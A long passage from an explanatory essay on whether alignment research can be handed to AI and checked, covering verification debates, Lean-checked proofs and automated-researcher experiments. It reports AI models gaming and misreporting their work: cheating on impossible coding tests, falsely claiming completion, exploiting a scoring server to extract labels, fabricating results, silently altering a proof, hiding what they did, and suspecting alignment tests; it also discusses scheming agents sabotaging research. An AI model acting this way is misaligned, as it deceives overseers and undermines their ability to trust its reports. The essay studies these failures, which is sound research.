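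This policy rejects many correct solutions to avoid accepting incorrect ones. In the earlier example, where one solution in ten was correct, an accepted solution had a 50% chance of being correct. Suppose stricter reviewers accept only 20% of the correct solutions instead of 90%, but just 1% of the incorrect ones instead of 10%. The chance then rises to about 69%. The reviewers now reject most of the correct solutions, but this matters little if more solutions are easy to produce.

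Wentworth thought the policy would fail against someone trying to fool the reviewer, because that person would look for work that seemed obviously fine. If deceptive work raised the reviewers' acceptance of incorrect solutions from 1% back to 10%, the chance that an accepted solution was correct would fall to about 18%, lower than before the reviewers became strict. Christiano agreed that a writer could hide a subtle trick in a program that looked obviously safe. But he strongly expected that somebody could point out the trick, and that he would then see that the program was not obviously safe.

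Christiano's policy also works only if some solutions are obviously correct. Many simple programs obviously halt, but nobody knows how to build a powerful AI that is obviously aligned. If every proposal remains doubtful, people who follow the policy will send all of them back.

### Confirming a flaw and ruling out flaws

Christiano thought that people could rely on AI to criticise work as well as to produce it. For example, it is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, because an attacker can hide one anywhere. But someone who reports a particular hole can show that it exists by breaking in. The recipient doesn't need to be able to find such holes, or even to follow the reasoning that led to it.

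A correct report of a flaw f needs only one demonstration. Someone who claims that a piece of work has no flaws has to rule out every possible f:

- There is a flaw: for some f, f is a flaw in the work.
- There is no flaw: for every f, f is not a flaw in the work.

Confirming a flaw in a proof can be much easier than finding it, as the history of the four-colour theorem illustrates. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood produced a map on which one of Kempe's steps failed. Other mathematicians could then confirm the flaw without having to find it themselves.

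A commenter objected that fixing every flaw an AI reports doesn't show that none remain. If people kept asking the AI for flaws and fixing them until it reported no more, the work might be sound, or it might still contain a flaw that the AI could not find or chose not to report. The commenter also noted that fixing one problem can bring back another, as when adjusting a medical test to miss fewer cases makes it raise more false alarms.

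Christiano asked for a case in which someone points out a real vulnerability and others still find it very hard to confirm. He had looked at entries from a contest for writing harmful programs that appear innocent, and found the tricks fairly easy to recognise once someone explained them. Wentworth replied that people would mostly not notice such cases if they existed, so the lack of known examples was weak evidence against them. He thought the unreliability of juries suggested that jurors can be unable to confirm a real fault in one lawyer's case even after the other lawyer points it out. But jurors might be unreliable for other reasons, such as not paying attention.

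Christiano had a good answer to the point that people might not notice flaws. Researchers can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see how quickly the difficulty grows. They can also ask people to construct hard cases in fields where someone can eventually settle who was right. The later experiments with human judges are partly an attempt to do this.

The two also differed over how reliable a check has to be. Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers may miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either. For fraud, he thought a meaningful chance of catching the culprit was enough to make delegation work.

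Whether people can check such work well enough depends on how much damage one missed flaw can do. If a project contains ten serious flaws and reviewers have an independent 90% chance of catching each, they will catch all ten only about 35% of the time. A bank can tolerate those odds because it survives most frauds and learns from them. A developer might not get to learn from the first serious flaw it misses in the alignment of a very capable system.

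### A weak checker and a strong prover

Fischer proposed a weaker version of Wentworth's claim, that people can't outsource work if they don't know how to verify the solution. But he thought even this was not quite true, because of interactive proofs, in which a checker with little computing power questions a prover who may have an unlimited amount. The checker asks unpredictable questions, so a prover making a false claim will probably get caught.

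Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks him whether she did. If he can really see a difference, he will always be right. If he can't, he has to guess, and the chance that he guesses right k times in a row is:

(1/2)ᵏ

After 20 rounds, this chance is less than one in a million. The woman has excellent evidence that the balls differ, although she still can't see the difference and has learned nothing about colour.

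This technique works for far more than coloured balls. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory has an interactive proof with a fast checker. These problems include all of NP and, most theorists believe, many more. A checker who can question two provers separately can handle even harder problems, much as a detective learns more by interviewing suspects in different rooms. Debate, an oversight method, draws on the same theory.

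Wentworth replied that complexity theorists assume away the usual obstacles to outsourcing. They begin with a formal statement of the problem, so they never have to ask whether the client has communicated what she wants or whether the statement matches it. The woman with the balls knows exactly which claim she is testing. If she wanted to know whether the balls were safe for a child to chew, 20 correct answers about colour would not help.

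Fischer mostly agreed, but thought this meant Wentworth had framed the problem slightly wrongly. In Fischer's view, outsourcing alignment was a problem because people can't specify or verify a solution, but that didn't mean specifying is generally as hard as solving. Wentworth accepted this as fair. He remained fairly confident that clients in practice do run into the trouble he described, and that people outsourcing alignment would too, but was less sure he had correctly explained why.

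### Mathematics that a computer can check

Mathematics is the best case for checking work that people could not have done themselves. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) described an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and noted that it was hard to tell whether the attempts were correct without expert review. One way around this is to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step and confirm that the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

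On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts covered 372 groups of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

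The rest were harder to judge. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day over a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs without Lean versions would contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae, one mathematician called some of the texts AI slop, and another said a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

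With a Lean proof, a reader can accept a result without following the argument. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses a 199-page manuscript that claims the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The function's zeros govern how prime numbers are spread out. The formal statement of the result takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. A mathematician who could never have found the proof can read those nine lines and see what the computer has checked.

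Somebody has to read the formal statements. A computer would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than two is divisible by seven, because there are no such numbers and so no exceptions. A formal statement could contain a less obvious mistake of the same kind. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. The reader also has to check that the proof adds no convenient axioms and doesn't use Lean's "sorry" keyword, which lets an author leave a step unproved.

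A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a simple theorem about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, with an incorrect proof that factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid Lean proof. Lean's check therefore confirmed the theorem but did not show whether the written proof was correct.

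Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. In one step, the bound in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding bound in the Lean proof needs five and is therefore weaker. They did not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times.

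The mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but more to someone who wants to learn from the written argument or build on one of its steps. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. But this result, like the one for halting, is about a general method that would handle every possible text. A reader with one ambiguous passage can ask the author to rewrite it.

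De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) described how mathematicians come to accept a theorem through a social process in which people read the proof, discuss it and use the result elsewhere. They doubted that anyone would do this for long, tedious proofs about software, and so they criticised the hope of proving programs correct. Computers can now check the tedious steps, but people still need something like this process for definitions. Mathematicians can trust the nine lines about the zeta function because many of them have studied and used that function.

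### Which parts of alignment resemble these cases

Some alignment research is like the Lean proofs. If an AI proves that a small network's output stays within certain limits for a given range of inputs, people can have a computer check the proof and focus on whether the limits are right. But nobody has a nine-line definition of pursuing what developers intend, and modern AI systems are much harder to prove things about than ordinary software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds called verification an important part of the portfolio, but doubted that explicitly written software would outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best.

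Finding faults in alignment methods is more like finding security holes. An AI might claim that a supposedly honest model will lie when it believes nobody is watching. The AI can supply the conditions, and researchers can run the model under them to check. They don't need to be able to find those conditions themselves, so Paulson is right about this kind of work. People can get a lot of use from an AI critic they don't fully trust, but they can't learn from its reports how many faults it has left out.

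An overall safety assessment has to cover faults that nobody has reported. Assessors need to judge how a system will behave in situations they haven't tried, including some where it could do serious damage. They might break this into smaller claims and check several of them well, as Boeing's engineers check the parts of a plane. They would still have to decide whether those claims together show that the system is safe. At present they have no formal definition of safety to check against, and no harmless way to test the whole system in situations where it could do serious damage.

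Choosing what to investigate is the kind of work that most resembles Graham's design paradox. Suppose an AI proposes a new theory of why models scheme and recommends that a developer change what it measures. A clear explanation and some successful predictions would help people judge the theory. But they would need to understand a good deal about scheming already to notice that the theory leaves out an important cause, so they would probably need to follow Wentworth's advice and study the problem before outsourcing it.

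## Is alignment research by AI harder to check than research by people?

DirectedEvolution treats solutions from AIs and from people as equally easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues, however, argue that errors in alignment research by AI will be systematically harder for people to spot than errors in human research. If they are right, people might be able to check a solution from a human researcher but not one of the same quality from an AI.

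Their argument is about the chain of agents described earlier, in which each agent helps people estimate how likely the next one is to be scheming. The developer needs the overall safety assessment to be calibrated and to show a low risk. If a calibrated assessor puts the risk at 1% for each of a hundred systems, about one of them will be scheming. A mistake at one stage can also spread to later ones.

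### How the chain can fail without scheming

Bowkis and colleagues worry about research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody has noticed, so that the developer deploys a misaligned system believing it is safe. This can happen even if every agent is doing its best. They set aside two other possibilities. A scheming agent could sabotage the research, which would make its errors even harder to find. The agents and researchers could also fail to find any way to align the next system, but they would know that they had failed and could stop.

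The errors can enter in two ways. An agent might run a sound experiment and draw the wrong conclusion from it, for example, that a model will be honest when it has real power because it passed a set of honesty tests. Or every paper might be correct, including about its own uncertainty, but whoever writes the overall assessment might combine them badly.

Scientists usually recover from errors like these by trying things and seeing what happens. Physicists gave up the aether when experiments went against it. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, have been less successful at correcting their errors. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note written for the institute's alignment team, suggests that alignment may lack tasks where researchers can safely learn by trial and error.

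None of this depends on who does the research. Human researchers also lack safe feedback, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors. They give five further reasons for concern about AI research in particular: training for approval, unfamiliar mistakes, correlated results, the large volume of work, and arguments that people cannot follow.

### Training for approval

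Bowkis and colleagues think that training an agent on human ratings will concentrate its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose an agent's first papers contain 100 errors, and reviewers notice 80 of them. After training on the reviewers' ratings, the agent makes only 8 errors of the kind they notice, but it still makes the 20 they miss. The total falls from 100 to 28, but the share that reviewers miss rises from 20% to 71%.

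On these numbers, training has improved the research. Reviewers still miss 20 errors, but there are far fewer errors in total. But training can also add errors on hard-to-supervise tasks, because raters prefer some wrong answers to right ones on those tasks. For example, many nineteenth-century physicists would probably have marked down a paper on light that left out the aether, so an agent trained on their ratings would have learned to include it.

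Human researchers also write for approval, since their careers depend on referees and hiring committees. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that this pressure is stronger on AI research. That seems plausible, because a researcher may receive a few hundred referee reports in a lifetime, while a developer can adjust a model after each of a vast number of ratings.

The problem gets worse if agents also choose how to measure success. Suppose an agent designs a flawed test of honesty, and other agents then look for training methods that score well on it. The flaw affects every project that uses the test, and the agents may find methods that score well because of the flaw.

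### Mistakes that a person would not make

Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model may be able to read the file name and detect that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a revealing name, so a reviewer might not check for it.

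This mistake is easy to fix once somebody points it out, but others may be less obvious. Language models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from slight clues in the style. So if an AI wrote a test, another AI could recognise it as a test, even if a human reviewer had read every word and seen nothing wrong.

Some unfamiliar mistakes are easy to spot. Reviewers can also learn a model's habits, and what they learn applies to all of its work because every copy has the same habits. But a new model may make different mistakes, so reviewers may not have long to learn each model's habits. Anthropic published its report on Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and its report on Opus 4.8 in May.

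Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers. Anthropic labels two as fabrication, three as ignoring a correction, and two as skipping an easy check, and some have more than one label. People do all these things too, but a researcher who invents a result risks her career, so her colleagues may reasonably assume that she hasn't. A reviewer who assumes the same of an AI will not look for invented results.

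### Cheating and false reports of success

Testers can measure one kind of false report by giving a model a coding task that it cannot complete honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite two such results. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples.

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Apollo Research, which tested the model before its release and found no deceptive actions on its other tests of covert behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, the model's system card, gives corresponding figures of 7% for the earlier GPT-5.4 and 10% for the earlier GPT-5.3 Codex.

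Claude's rate depends heavily on its instructions. Three secondary accounts reproduce figures from Anthropic's system cards: the website All Things How, the blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, and a set of notes called *Reward Hacking*. Together they give these rates of attempted cheating on impossible coding tasks:

| Model | By default | With an instruction not to cheat |
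|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |

Every figure in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, so each could come from as few as 40 attempts, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Reports on later models are mixed. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flaws in code unreported. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card describes a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 had to go beyond what the user intended. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees. OpenAI's examples of such behavior include making up research results.

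METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can handle, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other publicly available model it had tested. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR estimated that the model could handle tasks of anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was treated, and considered none of these estimates reliable.

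These results show that models misreport their work, but they are weak evidence that people can't catch the misreporting. METR noticed the cheating, and testers who have set an impossible task know that any claim of success is false. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. The figures also don't show that people would behave better, since Apollo compared GPT-5.5 with earlier models, not with programmers facing an impossible deadline.

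Developers may well train most of this cheating out of their models. But a model that never cheats could still misunderstand what causes scheming and write a persuasive paper that is wrong. Testers know in advance that an impossible coding task has no solution, but nobody would have a known answer to check that paper against.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even good papers can mislead people who treat them as independent evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N writes ten papers, each with some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, an error in that theory could make them all wrong.

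Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose people begin by thinking that Agent N+1 is as likely to be safe as not. Each paper favours "safe" by 3 to 1, meaning that its result is three times as likely if the agent is safe as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, people can multiply the odds:

3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1 in favour of "safe"

The risk is then 1 in 59,050, or about 0.002%. Now suppose there is a fixed 10% chance that a shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers are worthless and the risk is still 50%:

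0.9 × (1 / 59,050) + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

The risk is about 5%, nearly 3,000 times higher. Ten more papers with the same assumption would barely change it.

Keeping the 10% fixed is a simplification, because people should reconsider the assumption when they see the results. Suppose a sound paper has a 90% chance of favouring "safe" when the agent is safe and a 30% chance when it isn't. If a false assumption gave each paper a 50% chance of favouring "safe" whether or not the agent was safe, ten favourable results would be good evidence that the assumption was true, and the risk would fall to about 0.03%. But if a false assumption raised that chance to 90%, the risk would rise to about 9%. Agents that have learned to write reassuring papers would be closer to this second case.

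One reader replied to Bowkis and colleagues on LessWrong that they had exaggerated the danger of overconfidence. People trust work less when they know it may be sloppy, the reader said, so they might learn only as much from millions of AI papers as from thousands of human ones. On this view, the main problem with unreliable AI research is that people make slower progress than the number of papers suggests.

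This is a good reason to expect less overconfidence, but trusting each paper less does not solve the problem of shared assumptions. In the example, people might treat each paper as favouring "safe" by only 1.5 to 1. If they still multiplied the odds, their estimate of the risk would fall to 1.7% after ten papers and 0.03% after twenty, when it should stay at about 5%. They need to apply some of their doubt to the collection as a whole.

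Another reader compared the problem to pricing complex mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated how likely loans were to fail together using data from a period when house prices had only risen. The reader doubted that better ways of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody involved had a reason to question the industry's framing.

Shared assumptions can also be difficult to detect. Suppose you toss two coins and record three facts: whether the first lands heads, whether the second does, and whether they match. Any one of these facts gives no clue to either of the others, but any two determine the third. Research papers can depend on each other in a similar way, so reviewers who compare them in pairs might miss the dependence. New abilities can also make many papers fail together. For example, papers that assume a system cannot interfere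 with its own training may all become unreliable when a system learns to do so.

Papers by people can share assumptions too, and the same calculation applies to them. AI papers raise an extra worry because copies of one agent have the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training), training data and biases, whereas ten people from different laboratories may have learned the subject in different ways. Developers could use agents from several companies, but those agents may have learned from much of the same text.

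AI evaluators used in safety testing today may agree with each other because they share assumptions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a review on LessWrong, notes that the evaluators behind many of the card's findings come largely from the same family of models. The review concludes that the card's methods do not justify the confidence of some of its verdicts, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

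### Too much to read, and too strange to follow

Agents can also produce research much faster than people can review it. If reviewers have 1,000 hours, they can spend ten hours on each of 100 human papers, but only six minutes on each of 10,000 AI papers. Bowkis and colleagues expect that pressure to work quickly would make reviewers miss more errors in each paper. A larger body of evidence also has more places where a shared assumption can go unnoticed.

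An agent could pick out the most important papers for people to read, but people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead write a few new papers summarising the whole collection's findings. A second agent would then try to predict the original papers' conclusions from these summaries alone. If it succeeded, the summaries would have kept most of the content, but they might also have kept the errors.

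Eventually, AI systems might propose solutions that people cannot follow. The arguments might use concepts people don't have, or rules of thumb an AI learned from patterns in enormous amounts of data. Another reader on LessWrong thought the paper had overlooked the more ambitious hope for automated research, in which AI systems build a whole theory of alignment instead of testing one model after another. If the AI could state such a theory formally, a computer might check the proofs. But people would still have to decide whether the theory described real AI systems, which could be harder if the theory were unfamiliar.

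Developers can partly control both problems by asking for fewer papers and rejecting any argument that nobody understands. This would give up some of the speed that makes outsourcing attractive, so a developer racing a competitor might be unwilling to do it.

### What is easier to check when an AI did the work

People are not especially good at checking each other's research. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. The original studies reported statistically significant results 97% of the time, but the repeats did so only 36% of the time. In a 1998 experiment, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal was about to publish, and sent it to reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two of them each. Research by AI therefore has a fairly low standard to meet, although that standard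 may be too low for alignment.

Research by AI also allows checks that would be impractical with people. A developer can record every command an agent runs, restart the agent halfway through a project, and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. The developer can also ask twenty agents to repeat an experiment without telling them the original result. Few human researchers would agree to this, and those who had already done the experiment would remember the result.

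A reader who replied to Bowkis and colleagues has been building an interface for this kind of checking. Each project starts with a "contract" that states the hypothesis and the work to deliver, and each result comes with a script that reproduces it in one click. The interface also shows which projects share data or assumptions, so when a dataset turns out to be faulty, people know to doubt every project that used it. Another agent can try to disprove a result. The reader thought some of these ideas could work, but had not yet found a version they preferred to their usual way of working with agents.

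AI reviewers can also find errors in human work. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Six of the tasks were about alignment and required the model to rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments without a hint about what to look for. GPT-5.5's median score was 50.5%. On 20 harder problems that had each taken an OpenAI team more than a day to solve, the best score among three recent models was 5.8%. AI reviewers can help people, but these results suggest they will miss many of the hardest faults.

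The share of alignment research that is hard to check may also be smaller than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. *Can we safely automate alignment research* (Carlsmith, 2025) observes that much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. A reader who tests robots and other physical AI wrote on LessWrong that engineers in that field list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and keep searching for any they missed. This lets them measure part of what would otherwise be a vague judgement about safety.

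The same reader accepted that the method does not deal with correlated evidence, and that the hardest cases are systems that behave differently because someone is measuring them. Apollo found signs that this could become a problem. In 22.1% of samples, GPT-5.5 showed at least moderate awareness in writing that it might be taking an alignment test, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, but a good result is weaker evidence of alignment when models suspect tests more often.

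Researchers could test directly whether AI errors are harder to find. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a plan to give AI safety researchers faulty outputs, without telling them about the faults, and see how many they catch. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that a similar one might. To compare AI research with human research, the experiment would also need human papers with known errors, and reviewers who didn't know whether a person or an AI had produced each piece of work. But it would be hard to know what the errors were on questions where experts are systematically wrong.

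### What this does to the implication

Bowkis and colleagues make it plausible that alignment research by AI is harder to check than research by people, and therefore that people could achieve alignment even if they cannot outsource it. But they argue mostly from how AI systems work and from errors that people have already caught, and they do not measure how much harder the checking is.

Some of their reasons matter more to the implication than others. If every solution to alignment relies on arguments that people cannot follow, human researchers will not find one either, and both routes fail, as DirectedEvolution said they would. The volume of AI research is a problem only if developers ask for more than they can read. Training for approval, unfamiliar mistakes and shared weights matter more because they could make an AI's paper harder to judge than a human paper of the same length on the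 same subject.

Even then, outsourcing could still be better if the AI is right more often. In the earlier example, a human solution that reviewers accepted had a 50% chance of being correct. If reviewers accepted 90% of an AI's correct solutions and 45% of its incorrect ones, the AI would need to be right a third of the time for its accepted solutions to match that 50%. If it were right half the time, an accepted solution would have a 67% chance of being correct. But people would need to know how often the AI was right about problems like alignment, and they can't learn this just by counting how many of its solutions they accept.

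Being able to check a human solution is also no use unless a person finds one. Human researchers may need much longer than AI systems would, and developers may not wait for them. Few researchers are likely to work without AI in the meantime, since Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. A person might choose the question and write the paper while an agent designs the test and interprets the data. Reviewers who trusted the paper because a person wrote it could then miss the kinds of mistake that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

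## Which alignment research can people already hand to AI and check?

People can check some kinds of alignment research much better than others. In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by how people judge its quality. The easiest kind to check is what he calls "number-go-up" research, where people mainly need to see whether a score has improved. For example, researchers who want a model to cheat less on coding tasks can count how often it cheats.

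Normal science is harder to check, because people also have to judge whether an experiment was good and what its results mean. But new experiments keep correcting those judgments, and scientists have come to agree about a great deal. Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because mathematicians have strong methods for checking proofs. In conceptual research, no experiment or proof can settle a question in time, so people can only think and argue about it. His examples include philosophy and futurism, where people often keep disagreeing.

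Research can require great conceptual insight without being conceptual in this sense. Einstein needed such insight to develop relativity, but physicists could test its predictions. A theory of how a superintelligent AI would behave also makes predictions, but people would have to judge the theory before they could safely test those predictions.

Alignment research includes all three kinds. The discovery that training a language model on insecure code can make it misaligned in other ways was normal science. Carlsmith thinks such research has an advantage over biology, because researchers can look inside a model and run experiments at computer speed. But identifying new threats is mostly conceptual work, and so is writing a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough to use.

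### Judging the work and judging its source

People can judge research by reading it or by considering where it came from, which Carlsmith calls output-focused and process-focused evaluation. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone could try to follow its claims or look into the reputation of the professors who wrote it. Most real checks combine the two. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent and partly because he doubts the suspect could invent it, so the same alibi from a much cleverer suspect would be weaker evidence.

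Carlsmith considers an argument close to DirectedEvolution's, that if people could solve alignment without AI, they must be able to recognise a solution. He answers that they would only need to recognise a solution that came from a human researcher. A researcher usually has good evidence that her colleagues are trying to get the right answer, but may lack it about an AI. So she could reasonably accept a colleague's paper and doubt an identical one from an AI, even if she were equally good at spotting errors in both.

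People can try to get similar evidence about an AI. Suppose they can check its answers to physics problems of difficulty one and two, but not three. They could train it on the first level, see how well it does on the second, and treat the result as evidence about the third. A scheming AI could defeat this test by doing honest work on the second level so that people would trust it on the third. The test is most useful when people already have another reason to think the AI is not scheming, such as evidence from inside the model.

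### Automating the experiments first

Carlsmith proposes that people automate empirical alignment research first, then use it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. For example, a developer could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reach the same results. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people notice them. People would then apply the most successful methods to unanswered questions.

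He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances first. But he accepts that a safety case for that AI would be at least partly conceptual, so people would have to do some of the hardest checking before they had the AI meant to help with it.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that alignment research might be inherently harder to automate than capabilities research. Developers can eventually judge their capabilities work by how much money their AI earns, and perhaps later by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces. Alignment has no such measure, so people have to rely on their own judgement, which may be faulty. Capabilities researchers can also recover from failure and try again. If so, no amount of work on automating alignment research will remove the difference. Carlsmith replied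 that this was very possible and that restraint in developing capabilities was extremely important.

The objection is about which field is harder to automate, so it doesn't settle how much alignment research people can hand to AI. But it does weaken one of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism. He expects companies to put a lot of effort into checking AI research because they want to automate profitable sciences, and he hopes the resulting methods will help with alignment too. Those methods may not work for alignment if they depend on a final test that it lacks.

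Another reader thought that Carlsmith had underestimated how much normal science depends on conceptual work. The reader had found two very different figures for how quickly cells reabsorb a neurotransmitter, roughly one millisecond and ten. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both figures. The reader thought one experiment had not measured what the experimenters believed it had. Carlsmith replied that people could probably test this explanation once an AI suggested it. The reader still worried that people can't verify an AI's assurance that nothing is missing, just as they can't verify its assurance that there are no flaws.

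### A weak teacher and a strong student

The main experiments on automating alignment research came a year after the essay. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem that imitates people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A small language model labels examples, making some mistakes, and researchers train a larger model on those labels, wanting it to do better than the small one. In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot answers was better.

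The score for a training method is the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% recovers 15 of those 20 percentage points, so its PGR is 0.75.

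Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, since they worked a total of 800 hours and could submit unlimited attempts. But people had delegated much more than the coding, since the agents also proposed the ideas, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

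Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents found ways to exploit the server that scored their work, which held the correct labels. Some changed their prediction for a single example and learned the correct label by watching whether the score rose. On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. People detected and disqualified the cheating entries, and the paper concludes that people need to inspect the agents' methods as well as their results.

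Wen and colleagues could understand and verify the agents' ideas, and they report that this took far less time than proposing the ideas themselves would have. Leike's plan relies on this kind of gap between checking ideas and finding them. However, Wen and colleagues only estimated the difference and did not time the two tasks.

The methods worked less reliably on other tasks and on a larger model. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, results improved by half a percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. They suspected they had not found the right way to draw on Sonnet 4's existing knowledge. Even so, a high score on small models was not enough to show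 the method would help a developer.

Another difficulty in applying the results to AI more capable than people is that nobody can calculate a PGR without correct labels. The researchers had these labels because people can already judge the tasks in the study. For a task that only the AI could do well, people would have to trust a method because it had worked on tasks they could do. The study also used two small models and gives little evidence about a student trying to deceive its teacher.

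The project is still a small example of what Carlsmith proposed, since the agents were doing empirical research on oversight. Anthropic hopes that a method that worked across many fields could train agents to evaluate fuzzier research, such as deciding the scope of a project, but the agents have not yet found such a method.

### Ten failures that people already know how to measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train misbehaviour out of a small open model. The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours, and each method they tried had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

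The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks for each failure. The evaluator measured what fraction of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 33%. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by improving on the easiest benchmark alone. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

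Chen and colleagues checked whether the models had really changed by using a benchmark that the agents never saw. The leading method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. Selected methods also did better in almost every comparison on Petri, an automated audit that stages conversations meant to provoke misbehaviour. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the result depended on people choosing several good measures in advance.

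The study also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and overtook it after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the test of general ability.

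The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues treat the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. They paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run.

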